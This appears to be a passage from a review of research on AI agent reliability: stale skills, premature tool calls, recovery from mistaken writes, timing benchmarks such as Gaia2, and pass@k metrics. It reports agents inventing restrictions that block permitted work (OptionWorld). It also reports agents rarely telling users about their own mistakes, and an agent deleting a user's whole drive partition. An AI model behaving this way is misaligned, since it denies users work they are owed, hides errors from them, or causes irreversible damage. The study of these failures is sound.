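Results on the benchmark also provide indirect evidence about outdated priors, which Huang and colleagues did not test. Many developers let agents write down procedures that worked and reuse them in later tasks. These notes, usually called skills, are a kind of prior about how the environment behaves. Qiao and colleagues compared agents that collected skills by four different methods with an agent that had none. In the first version, all four methods raised the success rate. The agent using one of them, AutoSkill, did worse than the agent without skills in the third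 version and again in the fifth.

The clearest failures were on tasks where an update had made the most efficient route longer. Qiao and colleagues scored these tasks by counting only successful runs and giving less credit to those that wasted calls. In the third version, the agents using AutoSkill and EvoSkill scored zero, while the agent without skills scored 11%. A remembered procedure can evidently leave an agent worse off than having none, though skills often helped in other versions and with other methods.

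Qiao and colleagues propose a remedy called STEWARD, a program that supplies the agent with tools and skills. When a tool disappears, STEWARD deactivates the skills that depend on it and keeps them in case the tool returns. Averaged over the six versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 39.0% of tasks with STEWARD and 36.4% with the best of the four other methods.

A further comparison gives an idea of how much the updating itself contributes. Qiao and colleagues started from one skill library per model and either left it alone, rebuilt it from scratch for each new version, or edited only what had changed. The figures are success rates in per cent:

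| Treatment of the skill library | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.9 | 39.6 |
| Rebuilt for each version | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| Edited where tools had changed | 36.8 | 40.8 |

Scores were one to three points lower with the library left unchanged than with it edited, so on average the outdated procedures did only modest harm. Rebuilding the library took more computation than editing it, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower with the rebuilt library than with the unchanged one.

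## Why early mistakes persist

Wrong guesses and outdated procedures would matter less if agents noticed and repaired their mistakes. An unrepaired mistake can affect later turns through both the environment and the conversation. A mistaken write call changes the environment that later calls act on. The agent's replies also stay in the conversation, which the model rereads each time it produces an output. Repairing either the environment or the conversation leaves the other unchanged.

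### An extra stock on the watchlist

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a user asks an agent to add a company's stock to their watchlist but does not name the company. The agent should ask which one, but it assumes Apple, looks up the symbol with `get_symbol_by_name` and adds AAPL. The user later names Zeta Corp, and the agent adds ZETA.

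If W stands for whatever was on the list before, the watchlist develops like this:

| Moment | With the early guess | If the agent had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | W | W |
| After the request without a name | W + AAPL | W |
| After the user names Zeta Corp | W + AAPL + ZETA | W + ZETA |

The call that adds ZETA is correct, but it adds an entry rather than replacing one, so the two lists still differ by AAPL after ZETA is added to both. More correct additions would not remove that difference.

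By contrast, a tool that overwrites a value can erase an earlier mistake. If an airline's agent moves a booking to Saturday by mistake and then to Sunday, the new date replaces the wrong one, although the customer may still have paid a fee for the first change. Some premature calls therefore don't affect the final state, while others, such as the duplicate Tesla order, remain in it. The agent added Apple with the same tools it later used to add Zeta, so its early error was calling too soon, not choosing the wrong tool.

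Zhou and colleagues call the list "irreversibly contaminated". That may be too strong, because they don't say whether the agent had a tool for removing stocks. Even with one, the agent would have to realise from the name Zeta Corp that the earlier entry was wrong, although the call that added it had succeeded. It would also have to know whether Apple was on the list before that call, because removing a stock the user had put there would be a new mistake. An agent that never read the list before writing to it may be unable to tell. Finally, the agent would have to remove AAPL, keep ZETA and tell the user what had happened.

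In another of their cases, an agent asked the user for zip codes instead of calling a tool to look them up. On a later turn, it failed to fill the car's tank, which ended with 10 gallons instead of 40. Zhou and colleagues blame the early omission for the later failure, but the agent might have skipped the refuelling anyway, and we can't tell from one transcript.

### What can be undone

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An unwanted watchlist entry is reversible if the agent has a tool to remove it. A refund compensates for a mistaken payment, though both remain on the bank statement. Sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it.

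An agent can also make a mistake that cannot be undone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents, and in 42 of them the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a waitlist while trying out a booking system, and when its user asked it to undo this, it said it could not restore the person's place.

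### Whether agents reverse their own writes

The most direct evidence comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026). Ten open-weight models attempted tasks from BFCL, from the telecom and banking domains of τ²-bench, and from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers selected 129 moments from the 4,568 attempts, each just after an agent had made a mistaken write, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The tool had usually returned an ordinary success message. The researchers then restored each moment exactly and let 12 models continue from it.

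Every model continued with each of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, and a repair plan. The plan explained what the action had changed and gave a tested way to undo it if the researchers had found one.

A correction means that the mistaken change was gone at the end. A complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the task and leave protected data intact. If there is a user, the agent must also follow the company's policy and tell the user about the mistake. The figures are percentages of runs:

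| Model | Corrected, no help | Fully recovered, no help | Corrected, with plan | Fully recovered, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21 | 16 | 43 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| All 12 models | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

Across all models, the correction rate stayed at 2% when the agent received notice of the mistake or even its exact location. Most models left the mistake in place when they were told which call was wrong, so failure to detect mistakes is not the only obstacle. The two GPT models did not run the AppWorld tasks, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

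Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could establish neither for the other 57. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the 37 fixable mistakes from τ²-bench and BFCL and fully recovered from 32%. With a plan, it fully recovered from 54%. Nine of the 12 models corrected none of these 37 without a plan. The claim that agents do not recover is therefore fair for most of the models tested, but not for the strongest one.

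Several features of the test may have made recovery look rarer than it is. Most agents inherited another model's mistake, and they might handle their own differently. The hosted models and several of the open ones ran with little or no reasoning. The test also excluded mistakes that a later request would have overwritten, so the rates apply only to damage that needs a deliberate repair. On the other hand, the fixable mistakes were fairly simple, typically involving a single field.

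Most models also rarely told users about their mistakes. In τ²-bench runs without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error 74% of the time, but no other model did so more than 6% of the time. Many agents finished the task despite the mistake. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original mistake in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs.

Deleted records were especially hard to recover. On fixable AppWorld mistakes, agents with a plan restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs, but removed an unwanted record elsewhere in the database in 11 of 40. In 30 BFCL conversations, Dokme and colleagues checked after each step whether a repair was still possible. Fourteen mistakes were still fixable at the end. For another nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always at the mistaken call itself. Agents can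 guard against mistakes like these only by checking or asking a question before the write.

Designers can try to train agents to undo their mistakes. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes agents that begin calling tools before the user has finished a request. The agents' training data includes early calls that turn out to be wrong, followed by the steps that change or remove them. In the watchlist example, the agent would have to remove Apple, because changing the Zeta entry later would leave Apple on the list.

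An agent can also make matters worse because it doesn't know whether its write succeeded. Sah and colleagues let write calls succeed but withheld the confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, but only 46.7% of those successful runs also succeeded when the confirmation was lost. When the software repeated a call that appeared to have failed, it produced duplicates in 53.3% of trials. That figure reflects the retry rule as much as the models. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that the software check whether the action has already taken effect before retrying.

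Agents sometimes undid successful repairs. In BFCL, agents corrected the mistake in 84 runs with a plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of those runs. When the test software repaired the environment instead, agents undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs. The old call was still in the conversation, which may have led some agents to repeat it.

### Replacing the agent's earlier replies

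An early mistake can do harm even if no tool has changed anything, because the model may build on what it wrote before. Laban and colleagues suspected this from patterns in their logs. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a paper from September 2026, tests it by editing the conversations. Its experimenters reran the sharding experiment with 627 instructions and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The size of the loss varied between the five models:

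| Model | Drop from single-turn to sharded score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Grok 4.5 had the best single-turn score but not the smallest drop, so a model's score on complete instructions does not predict how much its score will fall in conversation.

The experimenters then took 2,973 finished conversations, kept every user message, and replaced each of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". They had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

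A shorter conversation might be easier whatever it contains, so they also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations they used for this comparison, the short version gained 0.069 and the length-matched version 0.068. Shortening alone therefore does not explain the gain. (These gains are larger than 0.027 because they come from a different, smaller set of conversations.)

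The overall effect is small partly because large gains and losses cancel out. Replacing the replies raised scores on function calls by 0.223 but lowered them on coding by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. It raised scores for four of the models and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.149. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, it turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures.

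The gain is also only about a seventh of the average drop of 0.186. Such a small gain is puzzling because Laban and colleagues found that models kept about 95% of their single-turn score when all the pieces arrived in one message, and the edited conversations contain the same pieces with only one-word replies between them. Those replies may set a bad example, encouraging the model to treat the last message as one more detail to acknowledge. If so, the experiment understates the harm from the original replies, but nobody has tested this.

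The most relevant figure for tool use is the gain of 0.223 on function calls. No software ran these calls, so the gain came entirely from changing the text.

### Replacing one reply at a time

The experimenters used a method they call Turn Surgery to find which replies hurt the model's performance. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and replayed the remaining user messages while the model wrote new replies. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations, all chosen because the model had done clearly worse in them than in a single turn.

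In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse. Two thirds of the conversations with a helpful edit had more than one, so the damage usually did not come from a single reply. How close a reply was to the end made almost no difference.

The 63.7% figure probably overstates how many conversations a bad reply had spoiled. Every conversation in the set had gone badly, and each got about six tries, so some would have gone better without any edit. If an unedited rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one of six would succeed 47% of the time, which is close to the 48.4% of conversations on pass-or-fail tasks in which an edit turned failure into success. The study doesn't compare the edits with unedited reruns, but it did repeat 60 of the strongest edits.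 Of these, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all the effects. The average gain of 0.027 is more reliable in this respect because those conversations included successes as well as failures.

Replaying recorded messages keeps the user's side constant, so an average difference between the original and edited conversations must come from the model's own earlier text. However, replaying can't show how a real conversation would have gone, because the simulated user in the original runs chose each new detail in response to the conversation so far. A real user who saw that the agent had added Apple might object at once, and one who received only "Acknowledged" might ask what was going on.

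The method also cannot undo a write. Replacing the agent's reply about Apple would remove the guess from the conversation but leave AAPL on the watchlist.

### When the conversation and the environment disagree

Many agent systems shorten or tidy up long conversations, which raises the question of what to do with a mistake whose effects remain. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, a November 2026 paper from Salesforce, tested several options. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the correct value for each slot and saving it. The researchers froze 319 attempts after an agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the conversation without touching the grid and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or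 wrong slots that the agent got right:

| Edit to the conversation | Slots right (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1 |
| A note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| A true note naming the mistake and the correct value | 65.8 |
| The mistaken call rewritten as if it had saved the correct value | 43.7 |

The last two versions both contained the correct value, but it helped only in the true note. In the rewritten version, the slot looked finished, so the agent had less reason to return to it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the loss was on other slots, which Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for.

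The true note helped mainly because it gave the correct value. In a separate test, a note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect, which fits the poor results of bare notices in SecondChance. A deployed system often won't have the correct value, but it can at least avoid rewriting a mistake as a success.

In a further AppWorld experiment, researchers independently varied whether the agent saw a success or failure message for an earlier write and whether the write had taken effect in the database. When the write was missing, the agent completed 28.5% of tasks after a success message and 45.4% after a failure message. When the write was present, it completed 48.8% after a success message and 38.5% after a failure message. In tasks where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs after a false failure message,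 compared with 4% after a true success message. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so its wording may account for some of the difference.

Such disagreements also arise without tampering. In the attempts from which the grid experiment drew its cases, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of these, the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved. The tool had saved exactly what the agent sent, but its confirmation did not show that the value was right.

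*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) instead gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This repairs the environment and keeps an accurate record of the mistake, but it works only if the software can restore the environment. For example, an airline can't undo a cancellation once another passenger has taken the seat.

### Committing to a path too early

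Agents may also fail to recover because they judge each step by how good it looks at the time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) studied this with all uncertainty about the environment removed. The agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a film and its director. The graph always contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see the available links. The diagnostic tests used Llama 3.1 8B by default.

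Wang and colleagues describe ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy:

π(s) = the action a with the highest score û(s, a)

A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest û(s, a), which is how promising action a looks in situation s. Suppose a looks better than b but leads to a dead end worth 0, while b makes a reward of M available at the next step. The greedy agent chooses a and misses the reward, which can be arbitrarily large. An agent that looks one step further ahead sees the reward and chooses b. The agents in AgentAbstain that cancelled a flight before looking for a new seat made a mistake similar to the greedy agent's.

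The proof shows that such traps can exist, and the experiment measured how agents dealt with them:

| Strategy | Average step of the first error | Fell for a trap at the first step (%) | Still succeeded after an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1.6 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search (keeps several promising paths) | 2.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

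The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates many possible futures, uses their outcomes to rate the next step, takes only that step and then plans again. To check that the first step mattered, the researchers forced the agents to start correctly, and the strategies then performed about equally well. When they forced a trap as the first step, every strategy failed.

This is good evidence that early choices decide the outcome in these graphs, but weaker evidence about tool use. Following a link, like a read call, changes nothing, so an agent that fails to recover has only wasted its steps. The default model is also small and old. Newer models may consider consequences as they reason, and the greedy formula would then describe them less well. In ALFWorld, where agents change their surroundings, FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement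 learning and allowed to reason before acting reached 77.4%, so most of this gain is possible without explicit search.

The study also gave its agents information that tool-using agents often lack. The agent with the watchlist could not learn which company the user meant by looking ahead, although it might see that a wrong guess would be harder to fix than asking the user.

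## Results and events that arrive late

An agent that plans several steps ahead still can't observe events that haven't happened yet. Suppose the airline's agent is moving a passenger from Friday to Sunday. While it works, the change fee may rise, the airline may cancel the Sunday flight, or a travelling companion who has to agree to the new date may not answer. A call that was right when the agent planned it can be wrong by the time the software runs it. Besides making a call too early, the agent can also wait until it is too late to act.

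### Four kinds of delay

Information can arrive late in at least four ways, which call for different responses:

| Kind of delay | Example | What the agent should do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tool result | A search for Sunday seats takes 40 seconds | Do work that doesn't depend on the result, then wait | Guesses the result or repeats the call |
| Event during the work | The airline cancels the Sunday flight while the agent compares fares | Read notifications between steps, poll (check repeatedly) for events that send none, and change the plan | Carries on with the old plan |
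| Stale fact | The change fee rises after the agent has read it | Read the fee again just before the write | Acts on the old fee |
| Reply from another person | A companion must approve the new date by Thursday | Follow up, and take any permitted step that keeps the option open | Never follows up, or lets the deadline pass |

For stale facts, the value of a second read depends on how quickly the fact changes. Suppose the fee changes at random, on average once every T minutes. The chance that it has changed t minutes after the agent read it is

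1 − e^(−t/T)

If acting on an outdated fee causes a loss of L and a read call costs r, the agent should read again when

(1 − e^(−t/T)) × L > r

With the earlier values of 20 for a wrong change and 0.1 for a lookup, the agent should look up the fee again after 18 seconds if the fee changes about once an hour. If the fee changes about once a month, the agent can wait three and a half hours. Even right after a lookup, the fee could change before the agent changes the booking. The airline could prevent changes at an outdated fee by having the agent state the fee in each `change_booking` call and rejecting the call if that fee is no longer current.

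### Tests that stop the clock

Many tests cannot reveal these failures. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, points out that tau-bench and the programming benchmark SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent works. An agent that thinks for ten minutes therefore gets the same score as one that gives the same answer in ten seconds. The pause also means that outside events cannot make a fact out of date between a read and a write, and deadlines cannot pass while the agent thinks.

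If the environment keeps moving, the formal model's second line needs one more term, dₜ, the time the agent takes over the step:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ, u, dₜ)

A test that pauses while the agent works in effect sets dₜ to zero.

In Meta's Agents Research Environments platform, simulated time keeps passing while the model generates text. Designers schedule events for a fixed time or for a set delay after another event. For example, a friend might reply one minute after the agent sends an email. Before each step, the software adds any waiting notifications to the agent's context.

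By default, the agent gets notifications of new emails, messages and calendar changes, but not of new products in the shopping app. An agent told to buy a pair of shoes as soon as they are in stock therefore has to keep checking the app. When there is nothing to do, the agent can call a tool that waits for a set time or for the next notification, and the simulation then jumps from event to event. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 50 scenarios on the platform, and every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time. Faulty timing in the simulator is therefore unlikely to cause many of the failures.

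The platform's smartphone environment stops the clock while the agent waits for the user. If a customer takes ten minutes to approve a fee, no simulated time passes, so this setup is a poor test of whether an agent would check the fee again.

### How Gaia2 checks actions

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the platform, with 1,120 scenarios set on a simulated smartphone that has 12 apps and 101 tools. Human annotators wrote 800 of them, 160 for each of five abilities: execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. The other 320 add noise to existing scenarios or replace apps with other agents.

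In an adaptability example from the slides for *Gaia2*, the user wants a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow and another with Adelaide on Friday. The agent puts both in the calendar. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday. The agent must delete the outdated entries, add Kaitlyn's new time and ask Adelaide for another date. The original entries were correct when the agent made them, so the example tests whether it updates them when the facts change. In a time scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

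The grader compares the agent's write calls with the shortest correct sequence, which the annotators supplied. Agents may make as many read calls as they like. To pass, an agent must meet these conditions:

- It uses each write tool the same number of times as the reference sequence.
- Exact values such as email identifiers match, and a language model accepts any free text.
- Each action comes after the actions it depends on.
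- Where the reference specifies a delay, the action comes no more than five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

This grader matched the human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

The method is stricter than a state grader. An agent that adds an appointment at the wrong time and then moves it fails the scenario, even though the final calendar is right. The method can thus detect a premature write that the agent later undoes. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a translated version of the benchmark, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) count this strictness as a drawback, because the method also penalises harmless mistakes that agents have already corrected.

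### Longer reasoning and missed deadlines

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that some of the original models passed, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
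| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score, 42.1%, but failed every scenario in the time category. As its reasoning setting increased, its score fell in that category and rose in the other four.

To find out how much of this was due to slowness, Froger and colleagues repeated the time scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but too late. It still failed the rest, so slowness was not its only problem. Some scenarios also call for several actions at almost the same moment, but the test software allowed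 only one call per step.

More reasoning doesn't always make an agent late. Claude Sonnet 4 did no worse on timing with thinking than without, perhaps because it wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should reason briefly about routine steps and save longer reasoning for hard ones. An agent could also think while it waits. In the cab scenario, the agent has three minutes to work out the order before it may have to place it.

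Models also miss problems that they could detect without a sense of time. In the ambiguity scenarios, the user asks the agent to report any conflict or contradiction, which it should do after carrying out the clear parts of the request. GPT-5 with high reasoning failed 48% of these scenarios.

An agent also needs to estimate how long its own work will take, for instance when deciding whether to start a search shortly before check-in closes. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted their running times on programming tasks, and both tended to overestimate them. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about half an hour, almost regardless of the task's difficulty, while Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. Giving the models more information about the task did not consistently improve their predictions. An agent that overestimates its running time may give up on work it could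 have finished. However, these tasks are much longer than a typical booking, so the finding may not apply there.

### Newer models and fixed plans

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entry newer than September 2025 when checked in June 2026, but two later papers give results for newer models.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, ran 128 of the scenarios, 32 in each of four categories. As an ordinary single agent, Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.0% of the time scenarios and 28.1% of the adaptability scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 28.1% and 37.5%. Both scores on the time scenarios are about triple the best from 2025. The 128 scenarios may be easier than the full set, and a single scenario changes a category score by about three percentage points, but the newer models have probably improved at acting on time.

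Caciolai and colleagues left out the time category. They counted a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which makes their scores higher than the single-attempt scores from 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.6% of the English adaptability scenarios and 71.6% of the ambiguity scenarios, while GPT-5.4 solved 58.8% and 41.4%. GPT-5.4's ambiguity score is below GPT-5's 51.9% despite the extra attempts, perhaps because it ran in different software and at its default reasoning setting.

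Feng and colleagues also tested systems in which a main agent delegates work to others. One of these, AutoAgents, fixes the team and its plan before work begins, so the plan can't be revised when a reply changes the task. It failed every adaptability scenario with all three models tested, although the same models passed between 21.9% and 37.5% of them as single agents.

A simple bound shows why infrequent checks are a problem. Suppose a delegated job must run for at least H steps before the main agent can intervene, and the plan stops fitting at a random moment during the job. The chance that the main agent intervenes within δ steps is then at most

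δ ÷ H

or 1 if that is smaller. With a 20-step job, it intervenes within two steps at most 10% of the time. Checking more often helps, but it also interrupts the work. When the main agent reviewed the plan more frequently, adaptability improved but overall success could fall. Feng and colleagues' own system instead lets the delegated agent pause and ask for a new plan when it meets an obstacle. It passed between 31.3% and 46.9% of the adaptability scenarios.

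Other benchmarks focus on particular kinds of change. According to *DynaWeave* (2026), ClawArena tests whether agents revise their beliefs as the evidence changes, SimuHome simulates a smart home that changes over time, and ToolMaze includes both temporary and permanent tool failures. An agent should retry after a temporary failure but needs to find another way to do the task after a permanent one.

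### Waiting for other people

Gaia2's time scenarios last five minutes at most, whereas a landlord or an insurer may take days to reply. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) simulates 60 days in each of eight people's lives. Each life contains 24 problems, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid after the user has paid it. The agent has to notice the problems itself in daily events and records, contact the right people, get any approval it needs and act before a deadline. An attempt succeeds only if later feedback confirms that the agent resolved the problem or preserved an option that the user would have lost.

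Six systems went through each life three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts. The next table shows how often they succeeded and the main causes of failure. Each cause is given as a percentage of the 1,936 failures left after the researchers excluded those due only to ordinary limits, such as a daily quota.

| System | Success rate | Information missing or not put together | Available action not taken or adjusted | Restriction the agent invented | Cause unclear |
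|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3 | 18.6 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.1 | 23.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.8 | 24.9 | 12.9 | 29.8 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 13.7 | 47.7 | 22.3 | 11.8 |
| All | 39.4 | 30.2 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 21.3 |

Errors in carrying out an action, such as a wrong argument or the wrong order of steps, account for only 2.0% of these failures. Most of the identified problems concern what the agent knew and whether it acted. In many cases, the agent had good reason to act but did not, which is the opposite of a premature call.

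More information alone would not have prevented many of the failures. In 49.5% of all failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Grok recognised 289 problems in time, with adequate evidence, but took no qualifying action on 128 of them. Claude Fable and Qwen had nearly the same success rate, but Fable more often lacked information, while Qwen more often held back because of a rule that didn't exist.

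In one case, Gemini noticed that a food business's inspection and pickup times overlapped. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was back by day 15, a week before the deadline, but Gemini never followed up. In another case, Qwen's request for a rent review failed on day 19 because the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". Five days later it was still waiting for that entry, although the rejection had not required one.

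Agents followed up much better when a reply told them what to do next than when they had to notice for themselves that they no longer had a reason to wait. Among the five systems other than GPT-6 Astra, all 99 requests returned for correction led to an accepted follow-up before the deadline, and 91 of these problems ended in success. All 126 partly resolved requests also led to an accepted follow-up, and 109 ended in success.

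Zhang and colleagues tested some of these explanations by restarting runs from a saved point. In two runs that Gemini had failed, all three continuations succeeded when the researchers supplied the missing facts, compared with none of three without them. Reminders to follow up or try another approach helped less. In the inspection case, one such reminder led Gemini to ask its question on day 22, but it did not carry out the solution until day 27, five days too late. In a separate experiment, a false note forbidding contact with anyone usually stopped Qwen3-Max from making a permitted inquiry. The model made the inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the note and in all 60 when the researchers corrected it.

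Comparisons between the systems require some caution because GPT-6 Astra ran in different software from the other five, and the cause of failure was unclear in 38.9% of its cases. Language models proposed the causes, although human reviewers checked each one against the record.

### Calling a tool before the user has finished

Delays also matter in spoken conversation, where people expect an answer within about a second. The method in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (May 2026) saves time by letting the agent work while the user is still speaking and while earlier tool calls are still running.

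Suppose a customer says, "Find me a flight on Saturday, no, on Sunday." The software passes the words to the model a few at a time, and the model may start a search as soon as it receives "Saturday". Each tool call has a number. When the model receives "Sunday", it can revise the search by issuing a new call with the same number, or it can cancel the call. The software then discards the Saturday result if the model hasn't yet received it, and cancels any calls that depended on that result. Each result carries the number of its call, so the model can match results to calls even if they arrive out of order.

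Write calls follow a stricter rule. The developers mark by hand which tools have side effects, and the software holds calls to those tools until a commit point, when the user has finished speaking and the model has either moved on to a new call or paused. Moving on or pausing is taken as a sign that the model has no more corrections to make. The design borrows from computer processors, which hold back speculative writes to memory until those writes are confirmed.

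The next table compares the method with an ordinary agent that waits for the whole request. HotpotQA has questions that need several searches, and TinyAgent has assistant tasks on a laptop. For the small Qwen and Llama models, each agent was trained for its own way of working.

| Model and test | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, speculative (%) | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
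| OpenAI Realtime, HotpotQA | 71.6 | 71.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI Realtime, TinyAgent | 54.9 | 53.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 68.6 | 67.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TinyAgent | 65.6 | 62.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, natural speech | 22.0 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, natural speech | 19.2 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

On the two standard tests, the method made agents 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast but lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The speedup came from working both while the user spoke and while tools ran, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

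The speculative agents were slower and less accurate on natural speech. The test used 177 recorded requests with hesitations, corrections and changes of mind, which make an early guess likely to be wrong. The two models sometimes got stuck repeating actions, but both are small, and a stronger model might do better. The timings come from only ten requests.

The method is safer for read calls because the software can throw away an unwanted search result, while an unwanted booking would have to be undone. Early reads can still waste money or computing power, and their results are slightly older by the time the agent uses them, which matters if prices change quickly.

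Holding a write until the user stops speaking keeps the agent from acting on half a sentence, but not from acting on an underspecified request. If the user said they couldn't make Friday's flight and the agent guessed Saturday, the software would still run the `change_booking` call once the user stopped speaking.

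## How reliability is measured and what the scores miss

An agent that guesses Saturday will be right for some customers and wrong for others, so one test run is poor evidence of how far a company can trust it. Researchers therefore repeat each task and count the successes in different ways. Let θᵢ be the chance that an agent passes task i on one attempt. The three usual measures are averages over all the tasks:

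- pass@1 = average of θᵢ, the chance that one attempt succeeds
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = average of θᵢᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed

The formulas assume that attempts at the same task are independent. Suppose a steady agent always passes six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing each task. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. The steady agent also scores 60% on pass@3 and pass^3, but the erratic agent scores 93.6% on pass@3 and 21.6% on pass^3.

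Pass@k suits work that someone checks, since a programmer can throw away two bad drafts and keep the third. Pass^k is a better measure for an agent that changes bookings unsupervised, because every attempt affects a customer.

### One success and twenty

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026, shows how much these measures can differ. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to run 18 models on 507 simulated workflows, 20 times each. The workflows come from retail, hotel booking, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and HR support at a consultancy. In each one, the agent has a written policy and a set of tools, and talks to a simulated customer who reveals some facts only when asked.

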